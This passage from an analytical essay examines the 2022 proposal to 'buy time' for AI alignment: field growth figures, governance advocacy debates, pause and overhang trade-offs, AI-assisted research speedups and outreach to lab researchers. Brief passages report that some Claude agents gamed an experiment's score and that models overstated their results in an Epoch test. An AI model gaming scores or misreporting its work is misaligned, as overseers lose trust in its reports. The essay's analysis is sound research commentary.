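|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | about 300 | 620 |
| Non-technical AI safety | about 100 | 489 |
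| Technical share of the total | 75% | 56% |

In 2022, before the proposal, McAleese fitted a curve to the data that projected 484 technical researchers for 2025. The 2025 figure turned out to be 620, but part of the difference comes from better counting. At McAleese's newer growth rate of 21% a year, a field of 620 in 2025 would have had about 350 researchers in 2022, instead of the 300 estimated earlier. The same rate gives roughly 750 in 2026.

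The counts are approximate. They cover organizations known for AI safety, so they miss many people in universities and companies who do relevant work without calling it that. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a member estimated that it had 18. Other counts may be too high. McAleese listed 25 non-technical staff at a Cambridge institute, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Errors of this size could change the shares by several percentage points, but they could not turn a doubling of technical research into a decline.

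Non-technical work grew nearly fivefold, much faster than technical work. If the field had kept its three-to-one split of 2022, about 280 people would have been in non-technical work in 2025 instead of 489. Technical work grew too, so the change came mainly from where newcomers went and much less from researchers leaving. A newcomer who chooses policy is a loss to research only if they would otherwise have become a researcher.

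Non-technical work is also a poor measure of time-buying work, because it includes general policy studies and leaves out technical demonstrations. Only 79 of the 489 non-technical people on McAleese's list work at groups classed as advocacy organizations. Of the 620 technical staff, 100 work at three organizations that specialize in evaluations. Half of those are at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the rest are at Apollo Research and at METR, which grew out of the project that Barnes led at ARC. None of the three existed as a separate organization when the proposal appeared. By the proposal's broad definition, much of the growth in time-buying work since 2022 has therefore been in technical research.

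There is little reason to credit the post with most of this. Governments and newspapers soon began discussing AI risk after ChatGPT was released. About 195 of the 489 non-technical staff in McAleese's list work at organizations that began in 2023 or later. Of these, 85 work at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, which are unlikely to have hired them because of an argument on LessWrong. A growing field with more public attention would probably have added policy staff and evaluators anyway.

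The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came closest to making the proposed switch. According to McAleese, its work on the theory of intelligent agents, which had 10 people, ended in 2024, and its advocacy work, which had 5, started the same year. But MIRI's leaders were already publicly pessimistic before November 2022 about solving alignment in time, so they didn't need to be persuaded that research might be too slow.

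### Where the three authors went

Larsen's career eventually followed the advice more closely than the field has. After the summer 2022 cohort, Larsen returned to MATS for its Winter 2023 cohort, under Nate Soares of MIRI, and continued that research at MIRI. Larsen then left to found the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington.

The Center for AI Policy announced its launch in 2023 with the goal of giving the United States government the ability to stop dangerous AI development. Its proposed law would create a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license advanced systems, with emergency powers to shut down frontier development. Developers would also be liable for extreme harm caused by their models, even if they had not been careless. CAIP's founders believed that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe development for several years. The 2022 list of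 projects barely covered attempts to buy time on this scale, and Mau had noticed that the use of government power was almost absent from it.

Larsen had moved to the AI Futures Project by the time AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, came out. MATS lists Larsen as one of the scenario's authors. The work is forecasting, which may influence policymakers and labs but is neither alignment research nor direct advocacy.

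Akash Wasil came from outside technical alignment research. Wasil was a PhD student at the University of Pennsylvania working on technology for mental health, and turned to policy after learning about trends in advanced AI, according to *Akash Wasil*, a biography from TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. Wasil later worked on AI and national security at the Center for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, according to Lawfare's *Akash Wasil*. In 2025 Wasil joined the majority staff of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2025) lists Wasil's subjects there as AI, semiconductors and export controls.

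Olivia Jimenez had been a community-builder, running programs at American and Indian universities to bring people into AI safety research, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Olivia Jimenez*. She later led specialist recruitment and special projects at the UK's AI Security Institute. She then became communications manager at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, where she also works on the government's capacity to deal with AI, according to the institute's *Olivia Jimenez*.

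All three therefore tried to influence governments at some point, although their proposal had focused on AI companies. Only Larsen left technical alignment research to do so. Larsen's move also follows most clearly from the post's reasoning, but the political changes of 2023 may have mattered as much as the 2022 argument.

### Should governance groups do research or advocacy?

A similar dispute arose within AI governance in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, who by then ran CAIP, argued that the field had too many people developing policies and too few persuading politicians to adopt them. Green-Lowe opened a series of posts by appealing for money and warning that CAIP would have to close unless it received funding within 30 days.

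Later in the series, Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had about 203 full-time AI governance researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe left out CAIP's ten staff members because they would probably soon have to leave the field. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Green-Lowe classified people from their websites and LinkedIn profiles and did not publish the list, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

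The argument behind the count resembles the multiplier argument from 2022. Governance research is useful when it makes advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. Green-Lowe compared the researchers to surveyors. One surveyor is well worth having for a thousand builders, but if only two people are building houses, neither should spend the year surveying. In a simple model where results are proportional to the number of researchers times the number of advocates, one more advocate would add 3.6 times as much as one more researcher.

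Green-Lowe also ranked work by how many steps it was from changing developers' incentives. A law changes them directly. Persuading a politician to pass the law is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on somebody else's proposal is three, and general theory is four or more. Green-Lowe thought much of the field's research was at the far end of this ranking and assumed a supply of drafters and advocates that did not exist. Meetings in Washington in December 2024 supported this complaint, as at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

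GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, took the opposite view in its annual report for 2025. It said that decision-makers often don't know all their options and the trade-offs between them, and that government bodies have too few expert staff. GovAI therefore produces analysis and trains people who can work in these institutions. Research is also a check on advocacy, which can lock in a bad rule or turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Green-Lowe replied that almost any serious policy would improve on the status quo, and that what passes depends more on the timing of public attention and the strength of a campaign than on the quality of the details.

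Both diagnoses can be true of different offices. A staffer who has never heard that AI systems are hard to understand needs a conversation, while an agency that already intends to regulate them needs to know which rules would work. Green-Lowe's count is decent evidence that the need for such conversations got too little attention, but its author was raising money for an advocacy group at the time. The surveyor comparison also assumes that the policies are mostly ready to use. If they are not, additional advocates will spread untested proposals.

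In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus announced that CAIP was closing for lack of funds after two years. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and obtained changes to three draft bills, but Kraus's notice lists eight bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. CAIP had also hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two early team members. Its closure shows that donors did not back this group enough to keep it open, which is weak evidence about advocacy in general.

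When the Center for AI Policy (2023) advertised for staff in its first year, it described Larsen as a former technical safety researcher and Green-Lowe as a lawyer and policy analyst. A lawyer who spends a year on advocacy in Congress gives up no alignment research, so the break-even delay for that year is zero, provided the work does no harm and the money would not otherwise have funded research. Comparative advantage therefore favors filling outreach and advocacy jobs with people from law, politics and communications before asking alignment researchers to leave their work. Researchers are harder to replace in technical demonstrations and in meetings where a lab's own scientists will question their claims.

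## Is extra time worth more just before advanced AI arrives?

The break-even delay of 1.2 days is based on the assumption that a month gained now is as useful as a month gained just before AGI. Larsen and colleagues called the period just before AGI "end time" and thought a month gained then was worth far more.

In the 2022 argument's main example, AI development continues at its usual speed until a lab is about to deploy a model that would lead to AGI. An evaluation then reveals misaligned behavior, so the lab pauses and warns other labs. A bad test result might not stop a company, but if it did, alignment researchers would gain time just before AGI arrives.

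A commenter asked how extra time could be worth more just before AGI arrives, since any delay moves AGI to a later date. The timing of the delay determines which AI models exist during the extra time. Suppose AGI is due in 2032. It might arrive in 2033 whether all labs slow down in 2024 or in 2031, but researchers would get the extra year with 2024's models in the first case and with 2031's in the second.

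### What does an early slowdown also provide?

The post gives six reasons why extra time just before advanced AI arrives is valuable. The authors say the first four also apply to an early slowdown.

| Reason | Does an early slowdown provide it? |
|---|---|
| The delay helps the whole field at once | Yes |
| The field has more researchers | Yes |
| Researchers understand the problem better | Yes, but less so if many have left research |
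| Serial research gets more time | Yes |
| AI assistants can help with the research | No |
| Researchers know how developers will build AGI | No |

An early slowdown would leave the alignment field as large in 2033 as a late one would, but only if the field's growth doesn't depend on AI progress. Many people joined after ChatGPT made AI hard to ignore, and they might have joined later if the labs had slowed down in 2022. Researchers' understanding also depends partly on the models they can study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had little that resembled a general-purpose AI, so an extra year then would have gone mostly into theory and small experiments.

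Serial research consists of steps that must be done in order, so adding people does not shorten it. Suppose a safety method takes four experiments, each lasting a year and building on the result of the last. If AGI is three years away, hiring more researchers won't get the method finished in time, but a one-year delay would. The break-even formula undervalues delay in this case because it treats all person-years as interchangeable. Larsen and colleagues said only that serial research could be the bottleneck, and did not estimate how much of alignment research is serial.

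The sixth reason is that a researcher who doesn't know which kind of system will become AGI may spend years working on the wrong one. For example, a safety technique for an agent that learns a video game from scratch may not work on a language model.

*Slowing AI crunch time* adds that governments and labs will probably be more worried near the end, and that a lab can only spend resources on making a dangerous model safe once the model exists. But many of these advantages depend on people realizing that the end is near. A lab that thinks AGI is five years away won't treat this year as end time, even if it is.

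### Spending a lead too early

The commenter Mau objected to using "time" as a single measure and wanted more emphasis on "end time", the period just before advanced AI arrives. Mau argued that slowing AI now mostly adds time well before that period, and that if careful labs slow down by giving up their lead over less careful ones, they may lose end time as a result. Standards, regulation and agreements against racing could provide more end time.

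For example, a careful lab might be on track to build AGI in January 2031, and a careless rival in January 2032. The careful lab can delay AGI by at most 12 months, because after that the rival would build it anyway. If the careful lab pauses for eight months in 2027, it would be on the brink of AGI in September 2031, with four months left to test and fix its system instead of the 12 it would have had without the pause.

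If a month at the end is worth k months in 2027, pausing early gives 8 + 4k months' worth of research, while saving the whole lead gives 12k. If k is 5, the totals are 28 and 60 months.

Saving the lead helps only if the lab eventually uses it. Near AGI, a company has more money at stake and may be less willing to wait. If a month at the end is worth k times a month now, and the chance that the lab will hold back is p, a saved month is worth pk months now on average. Saving is therefore better only when p is greater than 1/k. If k is 5, the lab needs to be more than 20% likely to wait. The lead may also be shorter than a year, since Larsen and colleagues guessed only that the leading labs were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors.

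The trade-off disappears if every lab slows down equally, because the careful lab keeps its lead. *Slowing AI crunch time* therefore concludes that buying time now "largely" doesn't use up time later, and that policies to slow AI now would make similar policies more likely later. The main exception is a slowdown that falls mostly on the leaders. A temporary ban on training runs that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) would stop the leaders while the others caught up. More expensive computing power would slow all labs about equally, and reducing the spread of ideas would slow the labs that are behind the most.

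Larsen and colleagues had made a similar distinction. They thought it was probably harmful to slow only the most cautious of the leading labs, but good to get the whole field to publish less. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a later, much more ambitious proposal by six people, including Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. They would slow research, force labs to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power usually shrinks the leader's lead, so this plan needs everyone to slow down together and can't rely on one careful lab to wait at the end.

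### Does progress catch up after a pause?

About six weeks after the first post, Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear AI should seriously consider slowing it down. An opposing view was that researchers should get close to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work at that point.

Rohin Shah, replying to a draft, gave two main reasons for doubting the value of slowdowns, even if they were feasible. One was that they would probably restrict careful companies the most. For example, limits on computing power for "AGI companies" might apply to the labs with safety teams but not to companies that say they are only building powerful tools. The other was overhang, which is unused computing power or known methods that allow a sudden jump in AI ability once a slowdown ends. Shah thought this would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

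AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains the worry with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban. If the computing power a lab can afford doubles every year, then when the ban ends the lab can train a model with 32 times as much as when it began. Without the ban, labs would have built several intermediate-sized models, and researchers could have found problems in each before the next arrived.

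Suppose AGI is five years away when this five-year ban begins, with half of the remaining progress expected to come from better hardware and half from research. During the ban, hardware improves on schedule but research stops. When the ban ends, the better hardware immediately takes labs halfway to AGI, and the remaining research takes another two and a half years. AGI arrives after seven and a half years, so the ban delays it by two and a half years.

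But the ban also changes which models researchers have to study. They gain five years with today's models and lose two and a half years with the more advanced ones that labs skip. If a year with those later models is worth more than twice a year with today's, the ban does alignment research more harm than good. In general, if labs recover a fraction c of the lost progress as soon as a pause ends, the pause hurts research when a skipped year is worth more than 1/c times a gained year. If a skipped year is worth 5 to 10 times as much, recovering 10–20% of the lost progress is enough to cancel the benefit. This is awkward for anyone who believes both that end time is very valuable and that an early pause would help. It's less of a problem if AGI is still far away when the pause ends, because labs then skip models that are only slightly more useful than today's.

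*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no historical cases of overhang. This is only weak evidence about AI. As a commenter on AI Impacts replied, most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not labs pause.

Computing power might get cheaper more slowly during a pause on large training runs, though. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* led to a dispute over whether chip development depends on demand from the leading labs. One commenter answered that the chips originally came from the video game industry, and that people would still want hardware to run existing models during a pause. The second point is convincing, because companies barred from training new models would still have good reason to buy better chips for the old ones.

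The post also separates the claim that a pause does harm from the claim that it helps less than it seems to, which people often confuse. In the five-year example, the catch-up alone shows only that the ban helps less. The ban does harm only if the skipped years were valuable enough. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested that the catch-up may be partial and gradual. In that case, AGI still comes later than it would have without the ban.

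How fast labs catch up depends partly on whether they can suddenly use much more computing power, since a huge training run also takes data centers, engineers and money. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that overhang doesn't matter if a limit on computing power is stable and labs can't evade it. Overhang becomes dangerous when a government suddenly lifts the limit or a lab gets around it. Methods are harder to hold back than training runs. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* warned that labs short of computing power might look harder for efficient techniques, some of which would also work at larger scale once the limit ended.

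Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, made a similar argument against holding back existing methods. He thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then face more abrupt progress. Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that using up an overhang is itself capabilities progress. It gave the example that at first only a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning. The technique took a few years to become widely known, and labs then made models much more capable by training them to use it. This is a good reason not to speed up progress now just to avoid a later jump, because that jump may be years away.

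A slowdown can also avoid much of the jump if it ends in stages. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends moving slowly through the critical windows of capability, where work to reduce risk achieves most. A gradually rising limit would let researchers study the intermediate models that a five-year ban would skip. It would be harder to run than a ban, because somebody has to judge when AI has reached a critical window and keep adjusting the rules.

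### Are AI assistants worth five to ten ordinary years?

Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth 5 to 10 years of research in 2022. A much shorter delay would then make up for the research lost by switching, provided that all the extra time came with assistants and the lost research would have been done without them. The break-even delay would fall from 1.2 days to between three and six hours for one researcher in a field of 300, and from six years to between 7 and 14 months if 90 of 240 equal researchers switched.

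The overall speedup in 2026 was smaller. In August, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This estimate covers AI research in general, and a company that sells AI has some reason to overstate the speedup, so a factor of two is a reasonable upper limit for that lab at that time.

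Anthropic also estimated that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from below 1% in February, as Ian Carlos Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. A 26% share also implies a fairly small speedup. If people did the other 74% at their old pace and Claude's part took no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 80% of the work to make research 5 times as fast, and 90% to make it 10 times as fast. AI assistants also speed up the work that people lead, so the true speedup is probably higher.

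OpenAI's researchers were using even more AI labor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work. This figure measures how much work the agents do, which can grow quickly without researchers learning much more. According to the same report, hard-to-automate tasks take up a growing share of researchers' work, and these tasks or a shortage of computing power could hold back progress.

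Coming up with new ideas is one of the hard tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for the research group Epoch AI whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. One human method is a small sample, and the models were a generation behind the best available by December. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped assistants would soon find the new ideas alignment needs.

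The most encouraging result comes from alignment research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model, standing in for the people, labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers then measure how far their method closes the gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, at a cost of about $22 per agent per hour.

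The agents easily beat the people on this task, but the task suited the agents unusually well. Every attempt received a numerical score, so they could try many ideas and keep those that worked. The models they trained were also tiny by 2026 standards, with half a billion and 4 billion parameters. Some agents gamed the score, which is a small example of the alignment problem. Much of alignment research has no reliable score, so if an assistant produces a hundred untested theories, people still have to check them.

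Judgment may be improving too. According to The Next Web, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 in another Anthropic experiment, which tested whether it could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities AI research requires are also becoming harder to measure. The 5–10 guess was about models close to AGI, so it could still be right.

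A year in 2026 was already worth much more than a year in 2022 because the field had grown. At McAleese's growth rate, it had about 750 technical researchers, up from 300. If AI made each of them almost twice as productive, they would do nearly five times as much research in a year as the field did in 2022, and more of that increase would come from the added researchers than from AI.

### What if assistants speed up capabilities research too?

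Even a tenfold speedup would not give alignment researchers more time by itself, because the labs use the same assistants to make AI more powerful. Suppose that capabilities researchers need T more years to reach AGI at their ordinary speed. If assistants make them C times as fast, AGI arrives in T/C years. If assistants make alignment research A times as fast, each alignment researcher does

A × T/C

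ordinary years of work before then. When A and C are equal, this is simply T, the same as with no assistants at all.

For example, if AGI is three years away and AI assistants make both capabilities and alignment research five times as fast, AGI arrives in about seven months, and each alignment researcher does three years' worth of work in that time. If alignment research becomes only twice as fast, each researcher does 1.2 years' worth, so the assistants have made the problem worse.

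A pause changes this if the labs stop capabilities research but let alignment researchers keep using their assistants. If the assistants make researchers five times as fast, a six-month pause gives each researcher an extra two and a half years' worth of work. Larsen and colleagues therefore limited their guess to cases where assistants help alignment more than capabilities, or where people manage to buy time once the assistants exist.

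The careful lab with a one-year lead faces the same difficulty. If its rival also becomes five times as fast, the rival can do its remaining year of work in 2.4 months, so the careful lab can wait only that long. In that time its alignment researchers do 12 months' worth of work, the same amount they would have done if the lab had used its lead before the assistants existed. AI assistance gives the lab a reason to save its lead only if it keeps its best models to itself, or if those models help alignment research more than capabilities research. The larger field and the clearer view of how AGI will work are still reasons to wait.

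Capabilities research may not speed up as much as the people doing it, because they still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated a far higher requirement, roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. But alignment researchers also need computing power, and they usually have much less money to pay for it.

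When everything speeds up, research that has to be done in sequence suffers most. Four experiments that each take a year will not fit into seven months unless AI assistants can shorten the experiments, and long training runs or months of observing a model in use may be hard to shorten. A pause during this period would give researchers time that even a very large number of AI assistants could not replace.

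## Does talking to AI researchers change what their companies do?

A late pause depends on someone inside a company taking a warning seriously and being able to act on it. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez ranked direct outreach to AGI researchers among the three most important ways to buy time, and Larsen hoped it would make a lab's staff more alert at the critical moment. A conversation delays AGI only if a researcher agrees to listen, comes to believe the danger is real, acts differently as a result, and thereby changes what the company does. People drop out at every step, so outreach can start well and still produce no delay.

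### Who is willing to listen?

Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into AI safety, emailed 200 to 500 of them a week to invite them to book a call. About 2.3% responded. Arkose could work with such a low response rate because it had thousands of people to write to, but a cold email is a poor way to reach a particular engineer at a lab.

Researchers who agree to talk are usually interested. Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022, and found 92 through papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous, and opinions were divided. Some expected the problem to disappear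 in the normal course of development, or thought testing would catch it before release. Many assumed that somebody else, such as the government or the leading AI companies, was already dealing with it.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, had a similar experience. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, including short chats at poster sessions, most of them with other PhD students. Most people were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn had expected, but the few professors and postdocs were the quickest to dismiss it. If the same is true in companies, outreach works best on the people with the least influence over decisions. Hobbhahn also found that starting with human extinction put people off, while starting with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what a model is doing,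 got them interested.

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had published conference papers to read or watch eight pieces and rate how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came second to last and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although both are popular in the effective altruism movement. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers and disliked philosophy and appeals to fear. Some asked for empirical evidence, which is one reason to build demonstrations.

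The ranking shows how much participants liked each piece, but Gates and Burns did not ask how much each one had changed anyone's mind. Several commenters noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about human extinction, so readers may have liked them because there was less to disagree with. Participants also knew who had written each piece, including a talk by Gates that came second of the eight. It averaged 5.4 out of 7 for liking, against 5.7 for Steinhardt's posts, and a commenter calculated that a gap this size would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

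### Does persuasion lead to action?

Gates asked 58 of the 97 interviewees whether they had changed their mind about something during the interview, and 24 (41%) said they had. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. Five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

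This is a good result for one conversation. But 15% is only about 14 people, their answers were self-reported, and a new action at work could be anything from reading a paper to changing research topic. There was also no comparison group, and AI improved quickly during 2022, so some participants might have become more worried without talking to Gates.

A few minutes of reading seems to have much less effect. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage, included for comparison, was an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and a dramatic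 near-future scenario had about the same effect as the news article. Unlike Gates, a written passage can't respond to a reader's particular objection, which may explain some of the difference.

Field's survey also shows that an expert's agreement that AI is risky can mean little. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 21% said they had a fair or good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and seek power. Those who knew such concepts tended to be more worried, and Field suggests that some skeptics haven't encountered the arguments. But the correlation is weak, and it could also be that worried people read more about the subject.

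The sample probably leans toward people who already cared about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those interested in the subject had more reason to reply. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship that Field had also attended. Only 16% of the sample worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about the labs.

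Hobbhahn was most disappointed that people who agreed AI safety was a very big problem still rarely changed what they did. Many PhD students asked how they could contribute, but often they wanted to present their existing project as safety research. That was reasonable for someone who needed to publish, since AI safety was not yet an established academic field. In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn reported talking more with lawmakers, journalists and civil society groups, and finding them much more receptive. Hobbhahn still guessed that fewer than one in ten had begun spreading the message or meaningfully changed what they did.

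The most impressive figure comes from Arkose, which held calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who gave feedback, 78% (about 126 people) said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If none of the others would have agreed, the share falls to 41% of all participants. Respondents gave feedback immediately after the call, so they could only report what they intended to do. Arkose followed up after six months but did not publish individual career changes, out of caution about privacy.

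The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and took about 190 hours in all. A single participant who went on to do a year of alignment research would work almost ten times that many hours, though this comparison leaves out the time Arkose's staff spent finding people and writing to them. Arkose closed because it couldn't raise money. Funders gave it almost no feedback, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

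If 2.3% of invitations led to a conversation, as at Arkose, and each conversation was as effective as Gates's interviews, 1,000 invitations would lead to roughly 23 conversations, 12 lasting changes of belief and three or four new actions at work. Probably few of those actions would delay AI. Arkose was trying to move people into safety research sooner, which adds to the alignment field but doesn't delay AGI unless their departure slows down a lab. Most of the people in the other studies were academics who have no part in deciding when a company trains or releases a model.

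### How many people can make the case well?

In a comment on *Ways to buy time*, Shah said he had asked at least 19 people for an argument for working on alignment that he did not consider clearly flawed. Two succeeded, one by arguing that the risk was not trivially small and the other by arguing that it was speculative but worth investigating. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could do this, or about 20 if they had to write the argument down beforehand and defend it without changing it.

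People often had no great response when Shah asked why a larger version of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to follow instructions, wouldn't just keep doing what its users wanted. An engineer at a lab would probably ask the same thing. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who had run a similar test, found that people also struggled to explain why RLHF would fail, and that some misquoted the machine learning literature or cited unusual papers as if they were settled science.

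The test had one judge and few participants. Two passes out of 19 are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1% to 33%. Shah called his worldwide figure guesswork. A commenter argued that most researchers had never needed to learn to make the full case, and could perhaps learn in one to three months. Shah agreed this was possible but did not expect many to try. His result is therefore a good reason to prepare people before they approach a lab, but weaker evidence that only 50 people could ever make the case.

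Lawrence Chan agreed with Shah that joining a lab's alignment or governance team was one of the best ways to buy time, partly because confidentiality rules shut outsiders out. But he thought some people were much better at explaining than at research, and that Shah undervalued a general sense within labs that AI risk is real. Shah replied that people with that general sense could end up worrying about the wrong danger. Everyone might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, for example, and then ignore warnings about general-purpose models because nobody was using those in high-stakes settings. He also said that in his experience people who call AI safety good don't usually act on it, which is what Hobbhahn had found.

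They also discussed why earlier criticism of the labs' alignment methods had achieved so little. Lawrence Chan thought critics had used the wrong vocabulary, published where lab staff wouldn't see their work and, worst of all, attacked methods the labs weren't using. Critics had spent a lot of effort on a theory from an academic group at Berkeley, while nobody seemed to have published a serious analysis of the plan OpenAI's alignment team was following. He knew perhaps five to ten people who could write one. By the end he had accepted Shah's main point that outreach does not scale, or at least scales no better than ordinary alignment research.

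### Which people make the decisions?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a discussion with Larsen that Wasil moderated. He thought the proposal brought to mind a crowd of people talking about AI risk to anyone at a lab who would listen. Wentworth wanted them to decide first which people should take which actions.

Wentworth compared influencing AI companies to selling software to hospitals. A seller could advertise in medical magazines, or it could find out who decides on software at each hospital and contact that person. He thought that 80% of the value of buying time lay in identifying the people and decisions that mattered and contacting those people. He thought persuading random employees might do some good, but not much. Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher who commented on *Ways to buy time*, similarly advised anyone worried about a lab to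 focus on its management rather than its researchers. Wentworth's advice is subtler, because a small group of employees other than the official leaders often controls the decisions that matter.

Larsen accepted that talking to decision-makers was much more efficient. But he believed that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, few of them far removed from its leaders, so he expected good arguments to spread upward from ordinary engineers. Wentworth conceded that with so few people, one could just talk to all of them. That is no longer possible, since in July 2026 LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 people at OpenAI and more than 5,000 at Anthropic.

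Wentworth called the underlying mistake the "epsilon fallacy," after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. For example, a programmer might spend a week making a slow program 0.3% faster and defend the effort by saying that any improvement is good, or that a hundred more like it would add up. The programmer should have looked for the slow part of the code, where the same week might have doubled the speed. The warning also applies to anyone who relies on the break-even delay. Gaining 1.2 days in a year may be better than a year of average research and still be a waste if the same person could have gained a month by talking to somebody else.

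When asked which decisions he had in mind, Larsen listed how to design and scale up models, whether to coordinate with other labs when AGI is close, and when to deploy a model inside or outside the company. He wanted labs to make only one change immediately, which was to stop publishing advances in capabilities. He thought outsiders couldn't know in advance what the right decision would be on the rest, so it was better to improve the whole company's thinking about risk. Wentworth found this worrying because if the people doing outreach can't name a decision they want to change, the people they persuade probably can't either.

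Wentworth also doubted that anyone could raise the standard of thinking across a whole company. He thought organizations with more than about 100 people almost never act sensibly as a whole, even when their employees are very capable. In a small team, everyone knows what the others are doing and can recognize good work. Managers in a large company can't, so they reward work that looks valuable, such as a new feature, over work that is valuable but hard to judge, such as fixing an obscure bug. People who are good at looking productive get promoted and then resist changes to the rules that promoted them. Wentworth thought such companies seldom reform and that new organizations usually replace them.

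Larsen replied that a company's culture need not be perfect, because if everyone knew that training too large a model would kill them, each employee would have a selfish reason to be careful. Wentworth answered that staff could still end up gaming the safety tests. If a lab releases only models that pass, staff who may earn promotion or publicity from a release have a reason to build models that pass without being safe. The company could keep the tests secret or reward people who find new failures, but Wentworth expected all such remedies to work only partly. He had more hope for a ban on publishing capabilities research, since anyone can see when somebody breaks it.

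Wasil asked for a concrete story in which an ordinary employee's concern made a difference. In Larsen's answer, OpenAI and DeepMind are racing toward AGI, and a junior OpenAI employee is running evaluations on a model during training. The employee sees on a graph that the model is rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people, stops the training run and shows the graph to the company's leaders. They inform DeepMind, and both companies stop. Larsen guessed that if they cooperated they would be about six months ahead of everyone else, and could use that time and their roughly human-level AI systems to solve alignment.

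In Larsen's example, the employee's concern matters most at the beginning. After that, the outcome depends on whether the leaders support someone who has just halted an extremely expensive training run, and on whether a competitor believes them. A company could make its leaders' support much more reliable with a written rule that says who may stop a run and at what test result. An outsider who wanted such a rule would need to persuade the few people who can adopt it, so Larsen's own example supports Wentworth's approach.

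### What has staff concern achieved?

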